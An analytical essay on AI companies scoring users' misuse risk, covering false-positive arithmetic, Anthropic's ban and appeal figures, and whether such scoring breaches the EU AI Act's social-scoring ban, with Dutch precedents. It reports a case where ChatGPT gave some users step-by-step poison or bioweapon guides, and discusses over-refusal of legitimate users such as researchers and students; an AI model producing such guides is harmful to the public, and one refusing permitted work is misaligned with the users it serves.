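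While planning its age-prediction system, OpenAI acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction* that even advanced systems would "sometimes struggle to predict age". It chose to treat people as minors when in doubt. The system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Keegan summarised in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teenage version and resented having to give up privacy to get out. OpenAI's help page gives no rate for this second error and says only that the system is "not perfect".

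Age is much easier to predict than malice. Teenagers are common, so a company can train and test its model on many known examples. A document can also settle any dispute about age, so an adult wrongly classified as a teenager can quickly correct the mistake. A microbiologist has no document that proves she doesn't intend to build a weapon.

### Why most flags can be wrong even with a good detector

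Malicious users are also rare, so even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the users it flags. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI company has 10 million users, of whom 100 want to cause serious harm. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others.

| | Malicious users | Harmless users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
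| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,989,900 |

The company now has a list of about 10,100 people, of whom only 99, or about 1%, are malicious. The detector makes few mistakes about any given person, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless users as malicious ones, so even a tiny error rate puts about 10,000 harmless users on the list.

The flag is still useful because it narrows the search from one malicious user among 100,000 people to one among about 100. That may well justify a closer look at the flagged users, but a company that banned them all would ban roughly 100 harmless people for each malicious one.

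A better detector would help, but its false positive rate would have to be very low. If the company cut that rate to 0.01%, it would still flag about 1,000 harmless people, and only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless users.

Human review can achieve the same result in a second step. Suppose reviewers recognise all 99 malicious users and wrongly confirm the flag for one in every 100 harmless people. The company would be left with 99 malicious and about 100 harmless users, but the reviewers would have to read some 10,000 cases. They would also have to notice what the detector had missed. If they see only the suspicious extracts and a summary by a similar model, they may repeat the detector's mistakes.

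The company could instead raise its threshold and accept that it will miss more malicious users. In practice, it can make both errors at once. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some of them received step-by-step guides, and OpenAI suspended the accounts. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers. Some of these people may have asked out of curiosity or to test the model, so the figure is not a count of malicious users.

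### When the same suspicion counts three times

A company might hope to solve the problem by waiting for more evidence. This second illustration shows how evidence would ideally add up. Start with odds of 1 to 100,000, or one malicious user for every 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose that a suspicious session is ten times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a probability in the light of evidence, one such session multiplies the odds by ten. Three sessions multiply them by 1,000:

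1/100,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1/100

The company now considers the user as likely to be malicious as someone flagged by the detector in the first illustration. After two more sessions, it would consider her equally likely to be malicious or harmless. After seven sessions in total, which a daily user could reach in a week, it would think she was 100 times as likely to be malicious as harmless.

This calculation is badly wrong for the microbiologist. Her sessions all look suspicious for the same innocent reason, that she works on pathogens, so the second and third add almost no evidence to the first. Multiplying by ten each time treats the sessions as independent evidence.

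Suppose, as an extreme case, that every malicious user looks suspicious in every session. One in ten harmless users is a specialist who also looks suspicious every time, and the other nine never do. The first suspicious session multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by ten, because it rules out nine-tenths of the harmless users. That leaves the 100 malicious users and about a million specialists, so the odds are 1 to 10,000. Further suspicious sessions don't change the odds, because everyone who remains looks suspicious every time. A company that multiplied the odds by ten after each session would overestimate them a hundredfold by the third.

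Real users are less uniform, and several sessions will usually reveal somewhat more than one session does. But the error mainly affects people with a steady, unusual interest, such as security testers, toxicologists and crime writers. A company can reduce it by looking for behavior it would expect from a malicious user but not from an honest specialist. For example, a twentieth question about viral proteins would add no new evidence about the microbiologist, but she would provide some if she gave different accounts of her employer in different sessions.

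The company therefore needs to know what is normal for the microbiologist. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, describes a proposal for AI companies to develop customer risk profiles to determine which activity would be suspicious. With the right profile, the company would compare her with other microbiologists, and most of the suspicion would disappear. But it would have to collect more information about her, and people who don't want to explain their work would still be subject to the cruder comparison.

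OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work and acknowledges that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. It has expanded vetted access for this reason.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

These illustrations show how errors arise, but not how often companies make them. The closest thing to public evidence is Anthropic's figures on banned accounts, which it has published for four half-years, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), with later editions in January 2026 and July 2026. The campaign No AI Lockout, which criticises how AI companies handle lost accounts, reproduces Anthropic's figures on appeals for the second half of 2025. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the published numbers.

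| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. Anthropic gives no reason for the increase alongside the figures. It may have become much less careful, but a growing user base or a wave of fake accounts could also have contributed.

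The totals also mix cases ranging from misuse to accounts opened in unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. A spammer with 1,000 automated accounts could be counted 1,000 times, while very few people might be banned as suspected weapon-makers. The totals therefore don't show how well the company infers intent.

The share of appeals that succeed isn't an error rate either, because only about 3.5% of the bans in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal, and the people who appealed were probably unusual. Wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than spammers do, but they may also give up and switch to a competitor. If every ban without a successful appeal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of the total. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. Readers can't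 tell from the published figures which number is closer to the truth.

Even the 42,000 overturned bans are uncertain evidence. Anthropic may have restored some accounts out of leniency after a real violation. It may also have rejected appeals from innocent people, since it reviews its own decisions. Some appeals may still have been pending when the period ended, and Anthropic has warned that its replies are taking longer than usual.

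To calculate the false positive rate, an outsider would need to know how many harmless people used the service and how many of them the company flagged. An independent reviewer could estimate this by examining a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts, but would sometimes have to guess what a user intended. Ban figures alone would still omit many of the people these systems misjudge, because a user whose account stays open under stricter filters or with a weaker model doesn't count as banned. The microbiologist, for example, would not appear in the table.

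## What exactly does the EU ban prohibit?

Article 5(1)(c) forbids providers and deployers from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies only if the resulting "social score" leads to worse treatment that meets the unrelated-context test or the disproportionality test.

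The European Commission treats these conditions as cumulative, so a system that fails any of them is outside the ban. The last two tests are the hardest to apply. An AI company's account-risk system, such as the one that flagged the microbiologist, meets the other conditions fairly easily.

### An AI system in use

The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A classifier trained on examples of misuse clearly qualifies, but a simple counter that suspends an account after three violations probably doesn't, unless a classifier decides what counts as a violation. Genicot points out that the GDPR's definition of profiling is wider in this respect, because it covers automated processing with or without AI.

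A company can't avoid the ban by building software only for its own use. The European Commission regards that as putting a system into service, and gives the example of a public authority that develops its own tool for predicting benefit fraud. The ban also covers systems that companies launched before February 2025. When an analyst reviews flagged accounts under the company's procedures, the company is the deployer, not the analyst, and it remains a deployer if it hires contractors to do the reviewing.

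The Act doesn't cover research and testing until a system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions. A company that ran a new risk model on live accounts to see whom it would flag therefore probably couldn't rely on it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Preventing a biological attack may well be a matter of national security, but a company that also uses the same risk score against spammers and fraudsters isn't using it exclusively for that purpose.

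### Evaluating or classifying people

Evaluation involves some judgement about a person, but classification doesn't have to. The European Commission gives sorting people by age, sex or height as an example of classification. ChatGPT's age prediction therefore meets this condition, even though it doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong. The microbiologist's flag is both a classification and an evaluation.

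Numbers, rankings and labels are only examples of scores. A running tally of flags would probably count too, because the company could use it to rank its users. OpenAI's safety summaries are harder to classify because they are short notes in ordinary language, with no grade. But a note that someone talked about hurting a colleague has much the same effect as a label if ChatGPT then answers that person more cautiously.

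The ban protects people, so scoring an organisation is in principle outside it. For example, Anthropic is evaluating a firm when it checks whether a security company has been registered for a year and employs certified testers. But according to the European Commission, the ban can still cover a group's overall score if the score combines evaluations of individuals and directly affects them, such as a score for all the employees of a company or all the students at a school.

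This exception could matter to universities. Suppose an AI company added up the risk flags of everyone at the microbiologist's institute, rated the institute as dangerous and gave all its staff a weaker model. The rating would nominally concern an organisation, but the company would have built it from individuals' behaviour and used it against them. Refusing the institute access because it has no biosafety committee would be different, because the company would not be evaluating anyone's behaviour. One-person firms are hard to classify, since a score of the firm is almost the same as a score of its owner.

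### Over a certain period of time

The European Commission interprets this to mean that the data must span some time. A one-off rating that uses data "from a very specific individual context" should not be enough. In the Commission's example of data that would meet the requirement, an authority watches a refugee camp with cameras and motion sensors and evaluates whether particular migrants are likely to abscond.

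This condition separates refusing a question from keeping a record of the person who asked it. A company that blocks a question about a pathogen because of its wording, and keeps no record, has judged only that request. If the company saves the result to the user's account and later combines it with other results, it has begun to evaluate the user over time. A company that keeps classifier scores for years, as Anthropic did in 2025, has the material for such an evaluation even if it rarely uses the scores.

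Neither the Act nor the Commission sets a minimum period. The several weeks of conversations in the microbiologist's case are probably long enough, but a single long evening is more doubtful. The phrase "over a certain period of time" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the evaluation instead of the data. A company that looked once at two years of logs might then argue that it had made only one evaluation. The Commission's reading rules out this argument, and the Commission warns against applying the condition in a way that allows circumvention. A company that deleted the flags every night but kept the label they had produced would presumably still meet the condition.

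### Social behaviour and personal characteristics

The Act does not define social behaviour. The European Commission interprets the term broadly to include volunteering, paying debts, obeying traffic rules and "behaviour when using certain services". Asking an AI assistant questions seems to fit the last of these.

The ban covers scores based on personal characteristics as well as social behaviour, so a company wouldn't escape it just by showing that someone questioning an AI system on their own isn't engaging in social behaviour. Genicot questions whether browsing history counts as social behaviour, and notes that social scientists have never agreed on what makes behaviour social. According to the Commission, social behaviour usually covers data from multiple sources. A company that looks only at its own service could cite this in its defence, but "usually" allows for exceptions.

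The European Commission lists many such characteristics, including a person's profession, interests, reliability, location and type of car. It classes them as known, inferred or predicted, depending on how the system obtains them. The microbiologist's employer would be known if she had supplied it, particularly if the company could verify it. Her profession would be inferred if the software had worked it out from her questions. The probability that she will misuse the model would be predicted. The Commission considers these differences relevant to a score's accuracy and fairness, especially when the processing is opaque or the data are hard to verify. This is a reason to ask users about their work rather than guess, even though asking is more intrusive at the time.

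The Commission treats "personal" and "personality" characteristics as essentially synonymous, but Genicot sees no reason for this. Personality traits come from psychological testing, while a personal characteristic could be any information that relates to an individual. He suggests that "personal characteristics" may be an even wider term than "personal data" under the GDPR, because the AI Act doesn't require that the individual be identifiable. If he is right, a company could not escape the ban just because it can't identify the owners of the accounts it scores.

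### Worse treatment because of the score

The Act refers to "detrimental or unfavourable" treatment. Detrimental treatment has to harm the person, but the European Commission interprets unfavourable treatment as meaning only that she fares worse than others. She need not belong to a group protected by discrimination law. The Commission gives the example of people an authority singles out for extra inspections because it suspects fraud. By the same logic, an AI company treats a user unfavourably when it opens her conversations to human reviewers because of a flag, even if they clear her. Giving the microbiologist a weaker model is a clearer example of unfavourable treatment.

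Rewards may count too, since favouring some people means treating others less favourably. For instance, if Anthropic used account trust signals to block fewer requests from long-standing users, newcomers would be refused more often than those users. That is unfavourable treatment in the Commission's sense, though a disadvantage this small might well pass both tests.

The score must also cause the treatment. A plausible link is enough, and nobody needs to have suffered yet if the system is intended to produce the adverse outcome or capable of doing so. A human making the final decision doesn't necessarily break the link, because the European Commission requires only that the AI's output play "a sufficiently important role". Genicot's test is slightly stricter. He thinks the score should play a decisive role, and that the ban is less likely to apply when the score is one of many factors.

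Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts and the company's staff suspend 200 of them. If the staff read the full conversations and cleared most people, the company could argue that their judgement, rather than the software's flags, led to the suspensions. That argument would be much weaker if the staff read only a machine-written summary and nearly always agreed with it. In both cases, the flag alone caused all 10,000 users to be reviewed.

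Buying a score from another firm does not exempt an organisation from the ban either. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that obtains a creditworthiness score from a specialised company. The Commission relies on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a German credit agency. An AI company could likewise fall under the ban if it rejected applicants because its identity-checking contractor had scored them as poor risks.

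A user's consent would not make a prohibited score lawful. The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions if the person explicitly consents or if they are necessary for a contract, but Genicot notes that the social scoring ban has no such exceptions. An AI company therefore can't avoid the ban by adding a clause about risk scores to its terms of service.

### How the ban became so broad

Besides leaving out private companies, the Commission's proposal of 2021 covered only scores of people's "trustworthiness". The final text contains neither limit.

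The original limits reflected an older idea. In 2019, Genicot recounts, an expert group set up by the Commission accepted that organisations often score citizens for a single domain, but worried more about what it called "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of someone's moral personality that affects every part of life. A recital in the 2021 proposal still assumed that public authorities would score people "for general purpose". The legislators removed this phrase as well, although Recital 31 of the final Act says that the ban should not affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose.

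Keeping the word "trustworthiness" in the definition would by itself have given an AI company little protection, because assessing whether a user might build a weapon is close to assessing whether the company can trust her. Removing the word matters more for classifications with no moral content, such as age prediction, which now meet this part of the definition.

A company could still argue that the legislators had only Chinese-style systems in mind. Genicot accepts that they presumably meant to ban scores of morality, integrity or trustworthiness, but finds that their wording covers much more. The drafting history supports him, because it would be odd for a court to restore a limit the legislators deliberately removed.

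The legislators accepted some monitoring for misuse. When they amended Article 5 in July 2026 to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, they listed "abuse detection mechanisms" among the safeguards a provider could use. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) adds that providers who control access to a system could track and report misuse, in full compliance with privacy and data protection law. The European Commission had already written that providers may sometimes need to monitor for prohibited uses, as long as this doesn't become general monitoring of their customers' activities. Neither text addresses what a company may do with a score from such monitoring.

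### Genicot's distinction between design and use

Genicot divides the ban into two stages. The first is the design of a score, meaning how an organisation develops it and what it is supposed to measure. The second is the use of the score and the consequences that follow. He finds nothing at the design stage that distinguishes social scoring from lawful scoring.

He finds it difficult to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that would not count as a social score, because social behaviour and personal characteristics together cover practically all information about a person. A credit score, for example, fits the definition because it evaluates someone by income, age, family situation and spending habits, yet credit scores can be lawful. He therefore concludes that a score can be illegal only because of how it is used, whatever its designer intended.

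An AI company might use an estimate of a user's misuse risk to decide which conversations its reviewers should read first. It might also use the estimate to close all of that user's accounts, including one for an unrelated product, or sell the estimate to employers. The software and the estimate would be the same in each case, but the argument that the company had broken the ban would be stronger for the account closures than for the review, and strongest for the sale.

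The distinction is useful but somewhat overstated. Genicot's summary of the definition of a social score omits the requirement that people be evaluated over a period of time, which is a matter of design. On the Commission's reading, a filter that judges each message separately and keeps no record produces no social score, whatever happens to the message. Design also affects how the two tests apply to a score. The choice of data helps determine whether the data come from an unrelated context, and harsh treatment is harder to justify when the detector is usually wrong. Good design alone can't make a score lawful, but it can make the score much easier to defend.

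Genicot and the Commission agree on several points, but the Commission's team had his draft, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. For example, his article and the Guidelines both contain the statement that "the treatment must be the consequence of the score", and he notes that the Commission has endorsed his analysis of causation, so on causation they are better counted as one reading than as two.

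Genicot and the European Commission disagree about how broadly to interpret the ban. Genicot argues for a broad interpretation that would protect people against disproportionate uses of scores. The Commission also calls the ban broad, in that it covers every sector, but says authorities should interpret the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly because they interfere most with the freedom of others and carry the highest fines. Under a narrow reading, a court might accept a company's argument that questions to a chatbot are not social behaviour. The court would still have to deal with the ban's reference to personal characteristics, which is hard to read narrowly.

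### What respondents to the consultation found unclear

Before issuing its Guidelines, the Commission asked companies, public bodies and campaigners which parts of the ban needed explaining. The think tank Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) analysed the 383 responses. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) gives these figures for social scoring:

| Part of the ban | Respondents who wanted clarification |
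|---|---:|
| Evaluation or classification by behaviour or characteristics | 168 |
| Use of data in unrelated social contexts | 146 |
| Detrimental or unfavourable treatment | 142 |
| Unjustified or disproportionate treatment | 134 |
| Placing on the market, putting into service or use | 42 |
| None of these | 46 |

The definition of a score worried more respondents than either of the two tests. Many called its terms vague and feared that the ban would cover credit scoring and fraud prevention. Others asked when an organisation may reuse data from one context in another, and when treatment becomes disproportionate. Some also asked what evidence an organisation would need to show that it complied.

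Seventy-four respondents said they knew of real systems that met every condition of the ban. They often cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms used social behaviour and personal characteristics to flag families' claims. Some also mentioned Uber, which they said penalises drivers with low passenger ratings.

The respondents were not a representative sample. Industry organisations and providers and deployers of AI systems made up 47.2% of them, and ordinary citizens only 5.74%, so CEPS warns that the consultation may under-represent the people whom AI systems affect most. Companies also have an interest in calling a ban unclear, since they may hope a clarification will exempt them. But Genicot, who wants the ban to apply widely, also finds the definition so broad that it hardly distinguishes one score from another.

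The Guidelines answered some of these requests. The European Commission confirmed that credit scoring and fraud detection can be lawful if they use relevant data and treat people proportionately. It also excluded simple averages of customer ratings, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate people. It mostly confirmed that the terms of the definition are as broad as respondents had feared. It gave no numerical threshold for disproportionate treatment and no example of a company screening the users of its own AI model.

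### Fines and the burden of proof

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

The European Commission expects providers and deployers to show during an inspection that their practice is legitimate and justified. They should explain how the system works and where its data come from. They should also show that they collected the data lawfully, that they used only data related to the context where they apply the score, that the system performs as intended, and that any worse treatment is proportionate. This burden of proof comes from the Commission's guidance, not from Article 5(1)(c) itself, so a court might allocate it differently.

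An AI company could find two of these points difficult. It may reasonably fear that publishing its thresholds for reviewing accounts would help attackers stay just below them. But it can explain the system to a regulator without telling the public, so this fear doesn't justify withholding the explanation from the regulator. Showing that the system performs as intended may be harder. If 99% of flagged users are harmless, as in the earlier illustration, the company would have to justify what it does to them.

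### Who enforces the ban, and since when

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, regulators in the EU's system for policing product safety. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case affects other countries, as one about a large AI company normally would, the authority must inform the European Commission and the authorities in those countries. The Commission can then decide whether the practice is prohibited, so that the same rule applies throughout the EU.

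In Denmark, two regulators divide most of the responsibility for the bans. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) is responsible for social scoring, manipulation and emotion recognition, among other practices, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The data protection authority handles the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

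Sources disagree about when enforcement began. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, reported that the provisions on national oversight and penalties would take effect on 2 August 2025. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates the formal start of enforcement a year later. The Commission wrote in the Guidelines that the chapters on governance, enforcement and penalties would apply from August 2025, but on 31 July 2026 it announced that enforcement of the prohibited practices would begin on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

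The Act itself explains most of the confusion. Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces as amended in 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and then lists exceptions. The chapters on governance and penalties are among the exceptions, but the chapter on market surveillance is not. The rules therefore arrived in three steps:

| Date | What began to apply |
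|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking it, and the duty of member states to appoint authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's procedures for market surveillance, including the right to complain to an authority |

Fines for social scoring have applied since August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that the Commission could penalise AI providers only from August 2026. That matches the date Article 113 sets for separate fines under Article 101, which the Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose AI models.

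No authority should be able to fine a company for social scoring that ended before August 2025, because the penalties did not yet apply. It is less certain whether an authority can now fine a company for social scoring during the following year, because the penalties applied then but the Act's own surveillance procedures did not.

The European Commission takes the view that users could rely on the ban in national courts from February 2025, without waiting for the authorities to act. This includes asking for an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop the practice while the case continues. The microbiologist could do this as well as complain to a regulator, but she would first have to discover that the company had flagged her.

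The first official actions under Article 5 have had little to do with AI companies' own users. In May 2026, Italy's data protection authority warned but did not fine Myndoor, a startup whose software analysed employees' messages on Slack and Microsoft Teams to infer how stressed they were. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) describes the warning as one of the first to invoke the GDPR and the AI Act together in a case about workplace AI. The case concerned emotion recognition at work, not social scoring, although Myndoor's software, like intent inference, inferred people's state of mind from what they typed.

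A few months later, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen finished its first inspections, which covered telemarketing among other industries. It announced this in September in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). A telemarketing firm could come under several of the bans the agency enforces, for example by using software that reads its call-centre workers' emotions or scores its customers.

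## When does user data come from an unrelated context?

The microbiologist asked her questions on the same service that later gave her a weaker model, and the questions were about the subject the company was worried about. If the company used only those questions, she would struggle to show that her data came from an unrelated context. She would have a much stronger case if the company had also bought her shopping history or passed its flag on to her bank.

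The ban's wording requires comparing the context in which someone is treated worse with the contexts in which her data were "originally generated or collected". Because of the word "originally", a company can't treat the last place the data passed through as their source. If a broker copies someone's posts from a forum for new parents and sells them to an AI company, the original context is still the forum.

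### What makes a context unrelated

The Act doesn't define a social context or explain when two contexts are unrelated. The European Commission looks mainly at purpose. In its view, a system fails the test if it uses data from another context "without an apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation, or in a way that leads to generalised surveillance. It adds that such use usually goes against people's reasonable expectations and breaks data protection law. FPF also sees a clear link to purpose limitation, the GDPR's rule against reusing data for incompatible purposes.

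The Commission's examples all mix relevant and irrelevant data. A tax authority selects returns to inspect using data on income, houses and cars, but also on taxpayers' social habits and internet connections. A welfare agency looks for household allowance fraud using the nationality of a claimant's spouse, her behaviour on social platforms and her performance at work. A labour agency decides which unemployed people to support using their age and education, which is acceptable, but also their marital status, chronic illnesses and addictions. All three systems break the ban, so a company can't make a score lawful by showing that most of its data are relevant.

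The labour agency bases its score partly on an interview with the unemployed person, and may well have learned about her illness there. If so, data can come from an unrelated context even when the organisation collected them itself.

It is less clear whether a statistical link is enough to make data related. An addiction probably affects someone's chances of finding work, and a fraud model might find that internet connections help to predict fraud. Genicot describes the same problem in lending, where some lenders have followed the slogan "all data is credit data" and consider the hour at which someone applies for a loan. He suggests that such data could be unrelated to credit even if the lender uses the score only for credit decisions. If a bank could defend its data by replying that its model is statistically valid, hardly any data would fail the test, because developers choose variables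 that predict something. The Commission's word "apparent" also suggests that people should be able to understand the connection without seeing the model's results.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Commission's examples draw partly on real events in the Netherlands, where the tax office runs a state scheme that pays part of working parents' childcare costs. In 2013, the tax office introduced a self-learning model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's variables was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores.

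When the model selected a family, the tax office immediately suspended that family's payments and a civil servant investigated. The civil servant couldn't see what had raised the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer.

Under the rules, the tax office could then reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as a missing signature or a late contribution. Poorer families often had the largest debts because they had received the most. If the tax office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments.

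Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Authorities took 2,090 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and June 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands figures in NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022). DutchNews (2021) cautioned that it was unclear whether the accusations had directly caused all the removals in an earlier count. The number of victims is also uncertain. Investigators speak of tens of thousands of parents, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report that the government compensated at least 20,000 people who weren't victims.

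The algorithm helped determine which families faced the rules, but the rules themselves caused much of the harm. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the wrongful accusations back to 2004, nine years before the algorithm existed, and Amnesty International doesn't attribute all the harm to discrimination.

The Dutch data protection authority objected to the nationality data for a reason close to the unrelated-context test. It found that the tax office didn't need to know Dutch citizens' second nationality to assess their claims. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the information also wasn't necessary for fighting organised fraud or classifying risk automatically. *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (NL Times, 2020) reported that the office should have deleted the data by January 2014 but still held it on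 more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

These findings predate the AI Act and rest on data protection law. But the Commission now says that a nearly identical system, which sorts families by income, dual nationality and social behaviour, fails both of the ban's tests.

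The tax office also kept a register of suspected fraud (the FSV), which combined signals from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. According to FPF, the data protection authority found this unlawful too, because the register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. The FSV is the Dutch system that most resembles an AI company's list of flagged accounts. An AI company could usually state the list's purpose more precisely, but it would face a similar objection if it kept every suspicion about a user in one file and decided later what to do with it.

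### SyRI and the danger of combining everything

Another Dutch system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), linked records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including debts, pensions, education and health insurance status. SyRI gave points for each sign of risk. Analysts examined the cases that passed a threshold and reported some of the people as worth investigating. The government used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas.

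One of its forerunners shows that data from a different part of life can still be connected to the purpose. In 2005, a project covering 65 municipalities compared water companies' consumption figures with the living situation of people on social assistance. Water companies collect these figures for other purposes, but the figures are relevant to benefit fraud because someone who claims to live alone and uses enough water for four people may not be telling the truth. The better objection is therefore that the authorities searched the water use of people they had no reason to suspect. The Commission's reference to generalised surveillance seems to address this kind of problem.

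The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the law stated its purpose specifically enough. But the law's 17 data categories covered almost every kind of personal data imaginable, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed to combine them. The government also kept the risk indicators and the model secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could verify them. The state did not appeal, according to ESCR-Net.

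An AI company could learn from this that a clear safety purpose doesn't justify collecting everything that might serve it. But the judgment is only an indirect guide to the ban, because it concerned a government's duties under human rights law, and the state described SyRI as using a simple decision tree, which might not count as an AI system under the Act.

### Which data may an AI company use?

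Prompts are easiest to treat as coming from a related context when they concern the risk the company is assessing. For example, a user's questions about pathogens are directly relevant to whether to give that user advanced help with biology, and users can expect a company to look at how they use its product.

Companies collect payment and device data when they run users' accounts. The Commission accepts that companies may assess customers for financial fraud using transactions, technical data from the service and customers' history, if these are objectively relevant. By the same logic, a card that has paid for five banned accounts is relevant to whether a sixth account belongs to the same person. It would be harder to justify using these data to infer personal characteristics. For example, a prepaid card and an old phone may suggest that a user is poor, but poverty has no apparent connection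 with misusing AI for biological weapons.

Public posts on social media may count as data from an unrelated context. The Commission treats behaviour on social platforms as unrelated in its welfare example, and notes that EU consumer credit law forbids lenders from obtaining information from social networks. Both examples concern people's general behaviour. But if a reviewer investigating a flagged account finds that its owner has publicly threatened to poison someone, the threat is obviously related to the investigation. Scanning every user's posts for warning signs, however, could amount to generalised surveillance, even if a few posts proved relevant.

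Data bought from brokers is the hardest to defend. In one of the Commission's examples of prohibited scoring, an insurer obtains people's spending data from a bank and uses it to set the price of life insurance. An AI company that bought shopping or location records to estimate misuse would be in much the same position. It might also be unable to tell a regulator where the broker got the records.

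Much depends on how the company uses nationality. It may need to record a user's nationality to obey a government order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. If it also used nationality in its misuse score and treated some nationalities as more dangerous, it would repeat the Dutch tax office's mistake.

Another company's ban is relevant only if the reason for it is relevant to the decision at hand. If one provider banned a user for repeatedly seeking help with nerve agents, another could reasonably consider that before giving him advanced chemistry help. A ban for sexual roleplay, or for opening an account in an unsupported country, would be irrelevant to that decision. A company that knows only that a user was banned can't tell these cases apart, so it should find out the reason before giving the ban any weight.

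### Is a general-purpose assistant one context?

A bank's data about its customers is mostly financial, but an AI provider's data can cover anything users discuss with its assistant. The microbiologist might use one account to prepare lectures, ask about antidepressants, draft a complaint about her head of department and decide how to vote. The provider stores all these conversations together. Whether it may combine them in a score could depend on whether they come from one context or four.

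A provider would argue that its service is a single context because the user chose one product and accepted one set of terms, and the provider collected all the data through that product. The Commission permits online platforms to profile users for safety on their services if the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate, and it doesn't divide a platform by topic. Providers also have a practical reason to look across topics. Someone might say in a conversation about work that he wants to hurt a colleague, and later ask about toxic gases in a conversation about cleaning products. A provider that couldn't consider the two conversations together would miss the danger.

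On the opposite reading, each part of life is its own context. The ban refers to "social contexts", which more naturally means health, work or politics than a company's product. It also refers to where data were generated, not only where they were collected, and a conversation about depression concerns someone's health wherever she has it. The labour agency example supports this reading too, because an illness doesn't become relevant to employment support when one agency holds all the information. Treating a whole service as one context would also favour companies that offer many services. If a single app handled people's messages, shopping, banking and medical questions, its owner could combine all that data without failing the test, which is close to what the legislators feared from China.

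Dividing conversations by topic is the better reading of the words, but it would be hard to apply strictly. A chat about work may turn to health, and the threat against the colleague shows that separating topics can hide something important. The most workable solution is to apply the Commission's criterion within the service and ask whether each conversation has an apparent connection to the risk being assessed. No court has yet chosen between these readings.

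The choice matters when a user's illness affects the help she gets. Suppose a provider finds that users who discuss depression are slightly more likely to ask dangerous chemistry questions later, so it gives them all less help with chemistry. The assistant then refuses to help a student with her chemistry coursework because she once asked about her antidepressants. If the whole service is one context, she fails this test and would have to argue that the restriction is disproportionate. If health and education are separate contexts, the provider has broken the ban. Looking for an apparent connection also favours her, because the provider is relying only on a pattern among other people with the same illness.

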